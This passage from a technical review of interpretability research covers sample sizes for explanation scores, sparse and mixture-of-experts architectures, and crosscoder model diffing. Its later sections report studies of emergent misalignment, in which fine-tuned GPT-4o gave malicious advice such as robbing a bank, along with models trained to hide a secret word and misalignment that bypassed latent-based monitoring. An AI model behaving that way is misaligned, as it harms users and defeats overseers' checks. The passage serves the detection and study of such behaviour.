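The threshold of 0.016 therefore covers only the noise from scoring a finished SAE again. Retraining the SAE or the subject model adds variation that the threshold does not include, and measuring that variation requires several training runs.

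### How many units to score

The number of units needed depends on how much their scores vary and how small a difference the researchers want to detect. For two independent random samples of equal size, the usual approximation is

$$n = \frac{2\,(z_{0.975} + z_{0.80})^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here *n* is the number of units per model, σ is the standard deviation of the units' scores, and δ is the true difference in means. The value 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, the chance of detecting the difference if it exists.

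Suppose the standard deviation is 0.2 and the researchers want to detect a mean difference of 0.03. The formula gives 2 × 2.80² × 0.04 / 0.0009, or about 700 units per model. With 250 units per model, they could reliably detect only differences of about 0.05 or more. Detecting a difference of 0.015 instead of 0.03 would take four times as many units, about 2,800. If the standard deviation were 0.3, which is within the range van der Ben and colleagues found for simulation, detecting a difference of 0.03 would take almost 1,600.

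If each neuron in one version has a natural counterpart in the other, the researchers can score both and analyse the change within each pair. When the two scores have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the change is $\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$, and the number of neurons needed falls from 700 to about 700 × (1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.5 would halve it to 350. Unreliable scores keep the correlation low. If two rounds of scoring the same unchanged neurons have a correlation of only 0.18, the researchers would still need at least 570 neurons. Testing each neuron on more passages might then help more than adding neurons.

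Scoring more units does not reduce the variation between training runs. Suppose a model's average score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.02. With one run per version, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of at least $0.02\sqrt{2} \approx 0.028$, even if the researchers score every unit. That is nearly as large as the 0.03 difference they are looking for. With five runs per version, the error from variation between runs falls to about 0.013.

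A larger sample of neurons cannot remove a bias caused by the corpus either. Suppose fine-tuning on contracts makes 5% of a model's neurons fire only on legal language, and the test corpus contains almost no legal language. The pipeline will drop these neurons from every sample because they have too few active passages. Scoring 70,000 neurons instead of 700 will only make the estimated difference for the other 95% more precise.

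## Which changes to architecture and training have raised or lowered the scores?

Researchers have changed activation functions, limited how many neurons can fire, added penalties during training and removed most of a model's connections, then measured whether the model became easier to explain. Most of these comparisons lack at least one of the controls needed to separate the effect of a change from its side effects. They also use different measures, so the largest reported number is not necessarily the largest improvement.

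### Activation functions and model size

In 2023, OpenAI reported that explanation scores rose when it trained models with different activation functions. Its summary doesn't give the size of the gain or how well the altered models predicted text. They could have scored higher because they were worse at predicting text, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

In the same work, OpenAI raised scores without changing the subject model. It used a larger explainer and had GPT-4 look for counterexamples and revise its explanations. Scoring optimised directions instead of neurons also had a large effect. As Atkinson and Feucht describe, the researchers started from a random direction in layer 10, had GPT-4 explain it and predict its activations, adjusted the direction to fit the predictions better, and repeated the process. The final directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with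 0.147 for the neurons in that layer, with no change to the model's weights. A researcher who scored neurons in an ordinary model and optimised directions in an altered one would therefore see a large gain even if the alteration had done nothing.

In its early work, OpenAI also found that scores fell as the subject model grew. Scores were also lower in later layers, which OpenAI suggests may be why larger models score worse. If the first 12 layers of any model scored 0.2 and all later layers scored 0.1, a 12-layer model would average 0.2 and a 48-layer one would average 0.125, even though the first 12 layers would be equally easy to explain in both. Comparisons of models with different numbers of layers should therefore report scores by layer as well as overall.

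### Allowing only a few neurons to fire

The best-controlled comparison comes from the Sparse Transformer, the five-layer model that Korznikov and colleagues trained on children's stories. Each MLP computes a value for all of its 8,192 neurons, keeps the *K* largest and sets the rest to zero:

$$\text{MLP}(\mathbf{x}) = V_{\text{out}}\,\text{TopK}\big(\text{ReLU}(V_{\text{in}}\mathbf{x})\big)$$

$V_{\text{in}}$ and $V_{\text{out}}$ contain the neurons' incoming and outgoing weights, and *K* is 8 in the main model. On average, a neuron therefore fires on about one token in a thousand. The researchers expected this to make each neuron specialise.

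They compared this model with three dense models, ordinary models in which any number of neurons can fire. For each of 100 random neurons per model, GPT-4o-mini wrote a description based on the passages that activated the neuron most. It then used the description to predict whether the neuron fired on each of 20 new passages, half of which activated it. The score is the average accuracy.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Accuracy | 95% interval |
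|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, narrow | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Sparse, eight active per layer | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

The sparse model scored higher than both the loss-matched and the width-matched dense model, so neither its loss nor its width explains the gain.

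Korznikov and colleagues describe the result as a 43% improvement over the loss-matched model, because 0.866 is 1.43 times 0.605. This percentage depends on where the scale starts. Random guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5. If the scale ran from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect answers, the scores would be 0.732 and 0.210, and the improvement would be about 250%. The same result is also a 66% reduction in wrong answers, from 39.5% to 13.4%. Reporting the gap of 26 percentage points is clearer.

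The choice of neurons is unlikely to explain a gap this large. The intervals imply a standard error of about 0.025 for each model, so the sparse model scores more than seven standard errors above the loss-matched model and more than five above the width-matched one. The apparent benefit of width among the dense models is less certain because the middle model's interval overlaps both of the others.

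The intervals do not cover variation between training runs, because Korznikov and colleagues trained each model once, all with the same random seed. A gap of 0.2 would be unremarkable only if scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of at least about 0.07. That would be a lot of variation for models that differ only in their starting weights, but the study's data don't rule it out.

Firing frequency is a more serious concern, because the constraint makes neurons fire rarely, which can make them easier to test. Some of the neurons that Korznikov and colleagues display fire on 0.01%, 0.03%, 0.12% and 0.45% of tokens. Neurons in a dense model can fire far more often, and the researchers did not compare neurons that fire equally often. One check would be to count a dense neuron as active only on the 0.1% of tokens where it is strongest. If dense neurons then scored about 0.87 too,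 the constraint would have removed weak activations without giving the strong ones a clearer meaning. That would still be useful, because the Sparse Transformer has learned to work without the weak activations.

The average could also fail to reflect a few neurons that fire very often. If four neurons in each layer fired on every token, they would account for half of all activations, but a random sample of 100 of the model's 40,960 neurons would include none of these 20 about 95% of the time. An average weighted by firing frequency would help show whether such neurons exist.

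The Sparse Transformer sets the neurons outside the top eight to exactly zero, so they pass nothing on. This avoids the problem that cast doubt on SoLU, where small activations could regain their strength after the step that researchers inspected. However, the attention blocks and the residual stream have no such constraint, and the explanation scores do not cover them.

Korznikov and colleagues also inspected 20 random neurons from the sparse model and found a specific meaning for each. One fires on "from" in phrases such as "tired from playing", and another on the colon or dash just before a story reveals a surprising object. A third fires on "lesson", as in "learned a hard lesson", and its outgoing weights most strongly promote "day" and "that", as in "learned a lesson that day". These examples support the high score, but the researchers did not inspect neurons from a dense model for comparison.

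### Small circuits and a dense copy

Korznikov and colleagues then looked for the smallest set of neurons that could produce a given prediction. For each of 16 story prompts, they added neurons to a circuit until the circuit, with every other neuron set to zero, gave the correct next word at least 95% of its usual probability. They reached this level for 15 prompts with 50 neurons or fewer, and the median was 12.

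A small circuit that is enough to produce an answer may not be the only one that can. For a prompt ending "looked in the", three neurons were enough to give "mirror" 96% of its usual probability. Yet when the researchers removed only those three, "mirror" still had about 90% of its usual probability, so other neurons could also produce it. The researchers report circuits only for the sparse model, and Arora and colleagues found sparse neuron circuits in ordinary language models too, so the median circuit size of 12 does not show that the constraint made circuits smaller.

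Another experiment shows how dense neurons might come to mix several meanings. The researchers trained a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers, which has eight times as many neurons. They measured how strongly each sparse neuron tended to be active when a given dense neuron was active, and the reverse. About 150 sparse neurons made up 80% of a typical dense neuron's associations, while only about 20 dense neurons made up 80% of a typical sparse neuron's.

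One dense neuron combined four unrelated sparse neurons, which promoted parts of the body after "own", verbs after "they", "again" or "in" after "together", and expressions of time after "upon". The dense copy was fairly accurate, with a normalised squared error of 7.8%, so nearly the same computation can run on neurons that are much harder to describe. The copy has the same width as the loss-matched dense model, which may have scored so low because its neurons also combine unrelated functions. However, a model trained on text from the start might not arrive at the same arrangement as one trained to imitate a sparse layer.

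### Constraints that apply only during training

The Sparse Transformer keeps its constraint when in use. In *Self-Ablating Transformers: More Interpretability, Less Sparsity*, Ferrao, Pepper and colleagues (2025) tried a constraint that they could remove after training. They gave a small transformer gates that rank its neurons and attention units by relevance to the input. At each training step, the model makes one prediction with all of its units and another with only the *k* most relevant in each group, and training reduces the sum of the two losses. To keep the second loss low, the model has to concentrate what it needs for each input in a few units. After training, the researchers remove the gates, leaving an ordinary transformer.

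They trained eight such models on children's stories, with *k* set to 1, 2, 4 or 8. In the local version each layer selects its own units, while in the global version a first pass through the whole network selects the units for every layer.

To save money, they computed explanation scores for only one altered model, the global version with *k* = 2. GPT-4o mini explained every neuron and simulated its activations. The average score was 0.46, compared with 0.41 for an ordinary model. This gap of 0.05 is weak evidence because it comes from one pair of models. Scoring every neuron removes the error from sampling neurons, but in van der Ben and colleagues' experiment, drawing new passages could change the gap between two models by more than 0.05.

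The altered model was also a worse language model, with a perplexity (the exponential of its loss) of 6.66, compared with 5.73 for the ordinary one. Ferrao and colleagues did not compare it with an ordinary model of equal loss, so the small gain in score may come from the altered model having learned less.

Their other measures cover more of the altered models. One is the size of the circuit for the task of naming the recipient in a sentence about giving. An automatic search, which removes connections that have little effect on the output, left 79 connections in the ordinary model and between 30 and 70 in the altered ones. The counts did not fall steadily as *k* decreased. In the local version, they were 36 at *k* = 8, 30 at *k* = 4, 54 at *k* = 2 and 36 at *k* = 1. The search used the same threshold for every model, so a model that performs the task less confidently might end up with a smaller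 circuit only because its connections have less effect on the output.

Ferrao and colleagues also trained a new SAE on each model. The ordinary model's SAE averaged 7.2 active latents per token. The altered models' SAEs averaged 4.0 to 5.5 and preserved slightly more of their models' performance. This suggests that the altered models' activations are easier to break down into a few parts, but those parts may not match the units the model uses. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether an SAE finds those units in their Sparse Transformer, where the real units are known. They gave the SAE as many latents as the layer had neurons, and the same limit of eight active at a time. The average cosine similarity between a neuron's output direction and that of the closest latent was only 0.465 for the SAE, compared with 0.709 for a transcoder trained to imitate the layer.

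In another test, the researchers built a graph for each neuron showing the tokens that activate it and their context. In the last four of the eight layers, neurons in the altered model responded to three to six types of token, compared with seven or eight in the ordinary model. The researchers take this as a sign of specialisation, but it could also mean that more neurons respond to particular words while the model's more abstract computation is no clearer.

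Ferrao and colleagues conclude that their altered models are more interpretable but less sparse. They call the models less sparse because the sum of the weights' absolute values went up. That sum is a poor measure of sparsity, since doubling every weight would double it without changing how many weights are zero. The finding therefore does not conflict with results that link interpretability to how few neurons fire.

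### Dropout, sparsity penalties and longer training in image models

In image models, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, measured similar changes without written explanations. For each neuron, they collected the images that activate it most, cropped them to the relevant part, and turned each crop into a vector with a separate model trained on images and text. Clarity is the average cosine similarity between the *n* vectors for one neuron:

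$$\text{clarity} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq j}\cos(\mathbf{v}_i, \mathbf{v}_j)$$

Polysemanticity is calculated by splitting a neuron's image vectors into two clusters and subtracting the similarity of the cluster averages from 1. If a neuron's images show two dogs and two cars, with a similarity of 0.9 within each pair and 0.3 across pairs, its clarity is 0.5 and its polysemanticity is about 0.68. Redundancy is the similarity between a neuron and the neuron most like it, averaged over all neurons. In studies with over 218 participants, people's judgements of clarity, polysemanticity and similarity correlated with the computed values at above 0.74.

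Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, made the neurons of the image network VGG-13 clearer but also more redundant. The redundancy fits dropout's purpose, since a network that can lose any neuron benefits from having others that do the same job. The researchers trained eight networks per setting so they could estimate the variation between runs, which neither Korznikov's team nor Ferrao's did. Dropout had little effect on ResNet-34 and ResNet-50, two networks of a different design, so the result may not hold for other architectures.

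A sparsity penalty on the neurons' activations improved all the measures, making neurons clearer, less polysemantic and less redundant. SAEs use a similar penalty, but this one acts on the network's own neurons, so researchers don't have to train a separate dictionary.

Longer training may help too. Dreyer and colleagues compared two ResNet50 models and found clearer neurons in the one with more extensive training, which was also more accurate. They infer that more training leads to clearer neurons, but two finished models can differ in several parts of their training. Researchers would need to vary longer training, data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) and other differences one at a time to separate their effects.

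Clarity scores may favour neurons for narrow concepts, as the two ResNet50 models illustrate. Both can recognise a Komondor, a dog whose white coat looks like a mop. The model with less training uses a neuron for mop-like textures, which also helps it to recognise mops, while the other has a neuron specific to the dog. The dog neuron gets high clarity because the images that activate it most are very similar. The texture neuron may score lower because its top images are more varied, even though a person can describe it just as easily. Dreyer and colleagues note that abstract concepts have low clarity. The measure also uses only the images that activate a neuron most, so it can miss weak, unrelated activations like those the SoLU researchers found.

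### Sending tokens to experts

Many large language models already restrict which neurons can act on a token, though mainly to save computing time. A mixture-of-experts model replaces each MLP with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) compared six such models with six dense ones to test whether this routing also makes neurons less polysemantic.

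Probes are simple classifiers that try to detect a concept from a model's activations. In one study, each probe could use only the *k* neurons whose average activation differed most between tokens with and without the concept. If one neuron is enough to detect inline mathematics, the model may have a neuron devoted to it, but if the probe needs dozens, the concept is spread over many neurons. Across 58 concepts, from parts of speech to features of computer code, one-neuron probes did better on mixture-of-experts models, often nearly as well as probes with many neurons. They tended to do better still on models that send each token to a smaller share of their experts.

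The comparison favours mixture-of-experts models. For each concept, Herbst and colleagues kept the best layer in a dense model and the best expert in a mixture-of-experts model. The dense OLMo-7B has 32 layers and about 350,000 neurons, while OLMoE-1B-7B has 1,024 experts (64 in each of 16 layers) and about a million neurons. With more candidates, the best one is likely to score higher even if a typical neuron is no clearer.

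The probes for an expert also use only the tokens that the router sends to it. The researchers start with equally many tokens with and without the concept, but filtering can upset this balance, and the procedure they describe does not restore it. They score the probes by F1. If a share *p* of the tokens have the concept, a probe that always answers "yes" gets

$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{1 + p}$$

A neuron that fires on every token has an F1 score of 0.67 when half of the tokens have the concept and 0.95 when 90% do. An expert that receives mostly mathematics could therefore appear to contain an excellent mathematics neuron when it was the router that selected the mathematics tokens. Separating the router's effect from the neuron's would require probing the dense model on a similarly filtered set of tokens, or using a measure that doesn't depend on how common the concept is.

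Herbst and colleagues also scored written explanations of whole experts. They measured how strongly an expert acts on a token by the size of the vector it adds to the residual stream. Gemini 3 Flash wrote a label for each expert from 20 of the passages on which the expert acted most strongly, then used the label to separate ten other such passages from ten that strongly activated other experts. Most experts had F1 scores above 0.8.

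Answering "yes" every time would have scored 0.67, so these scores are less impressive than they may look. The test passages and the passages used to write the label also came from the same 40 top passages, so the scores don't cover an expert's ordinary activity. Scores were highest in the model with the sparsest routing, but the study has no dense control and covers only three models, which also differ in size and training data.

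Some experts scored low because their labels were poor, not because the experts were hard to interpret. One expert promotes ordinary verbs after words such as "can" and "to", but the explainer based its label on a few words like "defeat" and "prevail" and described the expert as predicting verbs of achievement. With that label, the scorer identified only one of the ten passages where the expert was active, with no false positives, for an F1 score of 0.18.

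To test whether labels also reflect an expert's effect on the output, the researchers had Gemini 3 Flash write prompts in which a labelled expert should promote a particular word, and checked the prompts by hand. In most cases, the expert was the largest contributor to that word in its layer or among the top eight. But the test used OLMoE, which activates eight experts per token in each layer, so a place in the top eight shows only that the router selected the expert. The cases where the expert ranked first are stronger evidence, and so is the fact that the router did not select it on 80% of prompts written for other experts.

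### Removing connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues made transformers weight-sparse by limiting the connections between neurons rather than the number of neurons that fire. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) summarises the work and reports a few dozen connections per neuron.

The researchers judged the models by circuit size instead of explanation scores. For each of a set of simple tasks, they pruned each model to the smallest circuit that could still do the task. They then compared circuit size with pretraining loss, a measure of how well the model predicts the kind of data it was trained on. For models of a fixed size, setting more weights to zero made circuits smaller but predictions worse. Larger models had smaller circuits at the same loss.

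One task is to close a string in Python code with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit uses two MLP neurons, one that detects any quotation mark and one that distinguishes single from double. An attention operation then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. The circuit still does the task when the researchers remove the rest of the model, and the model fails when they remove only the circuit's few connections. The evidence for this circuit is stronger than the evidence for the "mirror" circuit in the Sparse Transformer, where the rest of the model could still do the task without the circuit.

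Part of the reduction in circuit size follows directly from the intervention. If a neuron has only a few dozen connections, any circuit that includes it is limited to those connections at that neuron. But the constraint does not guarantee that a small circuit can do the task alone or that a person can understand it. Circuits for more complicated behaviours, such as tracking a variable's type, were harder for OpenAI to explain completely. The company also acknowledges that large parts of the models' computation remain unexplained.

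### Where the measures agree and disagree

Limits or penalties on how many neurons fire improved results in the studies by Korznikov, Ferrao and Dreyer and their colleagues, which used three different measures. This makes it less likely that the benefit is an artefact of one scoring method, although all three measures may favour neurons that fire rarely. The sizes of the effects can't be compared, because the Sparse Transformer's 0.866 is an accuracy (chance level 0.5) and the self-ablating model's 0.46 is a correlation (chance level 0). EleutherAI also considers classifying whole passages easier than simulating activations token by token.

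The measures give conflicting results for dropout. A researcher who looked only at clarity would recommend it for VGG-13, but one who wanted each neuron to contribute a different concept might not. The sparsity penalty improved both clarity and redundancy, so it is the safer choice on this evidence.

The results on size also seem to conflict. OpenAI found lower scores in larger language models, but the widest of the three dense models in the Sparse Transformer study scored highest. Dreyer and colleagues likewise found a larger number of polysemantic neurons in a narrow image network, ResNet18, and a larger number of redundant neurons in a larger network, ResNet101. One explanation is that extra width lets more concepts have their own neurons, while extra depth adds layers whose neurons are harder to describe. Korznikov and colleagues changed the width and kept five layers, whereas larger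 language models are usually both wider and deeper. Larger models may also learn more abstract concepts, which would be harder to describe at any width.

### What the changes cost

The Sparse Transformer needed eight times as many MLP neurons as a dense model with the same loss. From 35 models with different widths and limits, Korznikov and colleagues estimated the loss as

$$L \approx 1.696 \cdot M^{-0.038} \cdot K^{-0.015}$$

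where *M* is the number of MLP neurons per layer divided by 256. Reducing *K* from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and making the MLP about 2.3 times wider cancels this. This smaller factor compares one sparse model with another, so it leaves out most of the cost of moving from a dense model to a sparse one. The researchers note that mixture-of-experts models expand their width without a proportional increase in computing. The Sparse Transformer doesn't have that advantage as it stands, because it has to compute all 8,192 values in a layer before it can select the top eight. Very wide, very sparse models also waste neurons. With twice the width and the same limit of eight, 22.9% of neurons almost never fired, compared with 3.5% in the main model.

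Self-ablation leaves the size of the finished model unchanged but makes its predictions worse. Perplexity rose by 13% to 22%, depending on the version, though Ferrao and colleagues state a maximum of 20% in their text. In the version with explanation scores, perplexity rose by 16% and loss by about 9%. According to the formula for the Sparse Transformer, making the MLPs about nine times narrower would raise loss by a similar proportion. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different architectures, but it suggests that predictions worsened substantially for a gain of 0.05 in explanation score.

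Herbst and colleagues compared most of their models at similar numbers of active parameters, the weights used to process each token. A mixture-of-experts model must still store all of its experts, so OLMoE-1B-7B uses about 1 billion parameters per token but needs memory for 7 billion. Developers already accept this extra memory use for the sake of performance, so any gain in interpretability would not require additional memory.

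Weight-sparse models are the hardest to justify on efficiency grounds. OpenAI describes dense models as fundamentally more efficient to deploy, and its sparse models are much smaller than leading systems. It proposes either finding more efficient ways to train for interpretability or extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models. Extraction would leave the dense model unchanged, so it would improve the explanation without making the model itself more interpretable.

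## Can automated explanations say what fine-tuning changed?

A neuron's explanation score can stay the same while the neuron switches from representing baseball to representing contract law, so researchers who want to know what fine-tuning changed have to compare what units represent. Describing every unit in both versions of the model would be slow, and many of the differences between descriptions would come from the explainer's wording. Model diffing narrows the search. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, defines it as identifying the features or circuits that differ between two models.

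### From a ranked list to a tested description

In the basic procedure, researchers run the same text through the original and fine-tuned models and record how active each unit is in both. They have the explainer describe the units whose average activation changed most, then test the descriptions by editing activations. If a unit is responsible for a new behaviour, amplifying it in the original model should produce the behaviour, and suppressing it in the fine-tuned model should reduce the behaviour.

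The original and fine-tuned models need to read the same text. A model fine-tuned on investment advice may write about shares more often, and its finance latents will be active when it reads its own answers. The original model's finance latents might be just as active on those answers, in which case only the text has changed.

The ranking also depends on how researchers measure change. If they use the absolute difference, a latent whose average activation rises from 10 to 11 outranks one that rises from 0 to 0.5, even though the second was inactive before fine-tuning. Latents that are active in every conversation can therefore fill the top of the list. Fine-tuning another copy of the model on harmless data in the same format helps identify these latents, because those that rise in both copies are not specific to the data under study.

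One SAE applied to both models may lack a latent for something fine-tuning introduced, and the latents of two separately trained SAEs may not match. Crosscoders are meant to avoid both problems.

### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder is an SAE trained on two models at once. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, trained crosscoders on Google's Gemma 2 2B and the version fine-tuned for chat. For each token, the encoder reads the activations of both models at the same layer and computes a single activation $f_j(x)$ for each latent. Two decoders then reconstruct the models' activations:

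$$\mathbf{h}^{\text{base}}(x) \approx \mathbf{b}^{\text{base}} + \sum_j f_j(x)\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}, \qquad \mathbf{h}^{\text{chat}}(x) \approx \mathbf{b}^{\text{chat}} + \sum_j f_j(x)\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}$$

Each latent therefore has one activation but two directions. If only the chat model uses a concept, the latent's base direction has nothing to reconstruct, and its length should shrink to zero. The relative norm difference compares the two lengths:

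$$\Delta_{\text{norm}}(j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\| - \|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max(\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\|, \|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}\|)}\right)$$

A latent's relative decoder norm is 0 if only its base direction has any length, 0.5 if its base and chat directions are equally long, and 1 if only its chat direction has any length. Minder and colleagues classify a latent as base-only if this value is below 0.1, shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and chat-only if it is above 0.9. The explainer can then focus on the chat-only latents, which seem to be what fine-tuning added.

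### Latents that only look new

Many chat-only latents turned out not to be new. The original crosscoder design keeps activations sparse with an L1 penalty, which charges each latent for its activation multiplied by the combined length of its two directions:

$$\lambda \sum_j f_j(x)\left(\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\|\right)$$

Minder and colleagues identified two ways in which this penalty can make a shared concept look specific to the chat model. One is complete shrinkage, in which the base model uses the concept so weakly that representing it would add more to the penalty than it would remove from the error. Suppose a concept adds a vector of length 3 to the chat model's activations and one of length 0.9 to the base model's, with $f_j = 1$ and λ = 2. Reconstructing the base model's vector would reduce the squared error by 0.81 but add 1.8 to the penalty.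 Reconstructing only part of it would also increase the total loss. Training therefore sets the base direction to zero, and $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$ is 1. The true lengths would give 0.85, which is below the chat-only range.

In latent decoupling, the crosscoder splits a shared concept into a chat-only latent and a base-only latent. If the concept's vector has length 3 in both models, a single shared latent with an activation of 1 adds 6λ to the sparsity penalty. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent that fire on the same text add 3λ each, for the same total. Because the penalty doesn't favor the shared latent, the crosscoder may learn the pair instead, and fine-tuning may then appear to have deleted a concept and added an identical one. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, in which the two latents pointed in exactly the same direction.

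To detect these errors, they developed a test called latent scaling. For a chat-only latent, they find the multiple of its chat direction that best fits the base model's activations:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_i \left\| \mathbf{h}^{\text{base}}(x_i) - \beta f_j(x_i)\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}} \right\|^2$$

They compute $\beta_j^{\text{chat}}$ the same way for the chat model and divide the base model's value by it. A ratio near 0 means the concept is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models contain it equally. Fitting the direction to the crosscoder's reconstruction errors instead reveals shrinkage, because the missing concept remains in the base model's error. Fitting it to the reconstructions reveals decoupling.

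The L1 crosscoder labelled 3,176 latents chat-only, and most of them failed the test. To fix this, the researchers replaced the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents in each batch of text. BatchTopK doesn't penalise length directly, and it discourages splitting a concept into two latents because each would take one of the limited places. Most of the latents that the BatchTopK crosscoder labelled chat-only passed the test, though there were fewer of them.

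The artefacts also lowered explanation scores. Among the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents, those most affected by shrinkage and decoupling had much lower detection scores than those least affected, which scored about as well as the BatchTopK latents. A researcher using the L1 crosscoder might conclude that chat-tuning adds concepts that are hard to describe, when many of the poorly described latents don't represent new concepts.

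### How much of the change the latents carry

Several of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only latents respond to different reasons for refusing a request. Another responds to personal questions, activating at 57 on "When were you scared?" but only 16 on "When are people scared?". To test whether such latents matter, Minder and colleagues added the latents' chat directions to the base model's activations and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then used KL divergence to measure how far the output still was from the chat model's normal output.

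Near the start of each response, adding all of the crosscoder's latents closed 78% of the gap between using the base model's activations and using the chat model's own. Among the 3,176 latents with the highest $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$ in the BatchTopK crosscoder, the half with the higher values closed 50% of the gap, and the other half closed 6%. Over full responses, all the latents closed only 59%, and the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more. Accurate descriptions of every latent would therefore still omit much of what chat-tuning changed.

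A crosscoder also cannot distinguish a concept that fine-tuning created from an old one that now responds to different text, because each latent has one activation for both models. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) instead retrains a dictionary at each stage of training while keeping its latents aligned. A latent has rotated if its direction changes but it still fires on similar text, and has been repurposed if the text changes too. This gives more detail about each latent, but retraining can itself cause differences.

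### Persona latents in misaligned models

OpenAI used a fixed SAE to study emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad answers starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on insecure code or on incorrect answers in one of eight subjects, such as health or law. A copy trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly. Copies trained on correct answers didn't become misaligned.

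The researchers trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on GPT-4o's activations on pre-training text. They applied it to the model before and after fine-tuning, using 44 prompts that can elicit misaligned answers, and ranked the latents by their average increase in activation across nine misaligned models. They then steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 latents and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment while leaving at least 90% of answers coherent. Finally, they described these ten latents, partly by hand and partly with OpenAI's o3 model.

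The strongest of the ten, which the researchers call the "toxic persona" latent, activates on speech by morally questionable characters. Amplifying it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The change in its activation separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. Several of the other nine respond to sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice.

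Steering contributed more to this result than the descriptions did. Two of the ten latents are labelled "misc. fiction/narration" and "first person narrative", which a reader of 1,000 descriptions would have no reason to connect with misalignment. A reader also can't tell from the descriptions which misaligned behaviours a latent causes. Amplifying the toxic persona latent increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, whereas one of the sarcasm latents could cause factual errors.

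*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) applied a similar ranking to other models and sorted the most-changed latents by their explanations. Most of these latents tracked things with no apparent connection to alignment, such as particular tokens or the structure of a conversation. But in every model, latents for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play had become more active, while latents for refusal and empathetic language had become less active. A reader who didn't know what had gone wrong would have had to pick out these relevant explanations from many others.

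The toxic persona latent also became more active before misalignment appeared. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect training data, its activation rose substantially at 5% incorrect data, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared only at 25% incorrect data for health advice and 75% for code. However, the researchers had chosen this latent using prompts they already knew would reveal the misalignment. When they ranked latents on the fine-tuning data instead, the toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still among the top 100. They didn't test whether someone who didn't know which behaviour to look for could identify the harmful latents by steering.

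Monitoring a few latents may also stop working if training bypasses them. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites an experiment that penalised misalignment latents during fine-tuning. The model had still become misaligned by the second pass through the data.

### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Researchers can detect narrow fine-tuning even without an SAE. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) ran original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 samples of unrelated web text. At each of the first five token positions, they subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and averaged the differences across samples. They call their method the Activation Difference Lens (ADL).

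They interpreted the average difference mainly by inserting it into a prompt that leads a model to name a related token, and by adding a multiple of it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answered ordinary requests. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences. When they asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, adding the difference made it write about "cozy cat coffee".

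To measure how useful these clues were, the researchers gave them to an interpretability agent, a language model that forms hypotheses about the fine-tuning and tests them by questioning both versions of the model. They used 33 models with known changes, including some trained on false facts, some trained on harmful advice, and some trained to play a game in which they hide a secret word. A grader scored the agent's final description from 1 to 5. A description generally had to identify the broad topic to score a 2, and had to include details to score higher.

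| Agent based on GPT-5 | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|
| ADL clues and 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| ADL clues and no questions | 82% | 24% |
| No ADL clues and 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

The clues helped the agent far more than an extra 45 questions did. But the agent usually learned the topic of the fine-tuning rather than the details. For example, it learned that a model had trained on material about baking cakes, but not which false facts the model had absorbed.

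The researchers suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, the model can lower its loss by always giving cake-related words a higher probability, even at the start of an unrelated text. When the researchers removed the average difference from the fine-tuned models' activations, predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse, but predictions on ordinary text improved for two of the three models.

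The 91% success rate also may not carry over to ordinary fine-tuning. Adding one ordinary document for every ten fine-tuning documents weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of each, no agent averaged a grade above 2. Broad chat-tuning left few or no traces that the researchers could detect.

### Comparing what the models write

Mixing in ordinary data seems to have hidden the traces from ADL without removing them from the model. Kocher, West and colleagues (*Diff Mining*, 2026) compared the logits behind the two models' next-token probabilities. At each position in a sample of web text, they recorded the tokens whose logits had risen most after fine-tuning, then counted which tokens they had recorded most often. A model fine-tuned on cake recipes might give "cake" a slightly higher logit everywhere, even if it never writes the word. This method found more relevant tokens than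 ADL at every mixing ratio, including two ordinary documents for each fine-tuning document. An agent with these tokens also described the fine-tuning more accurately.

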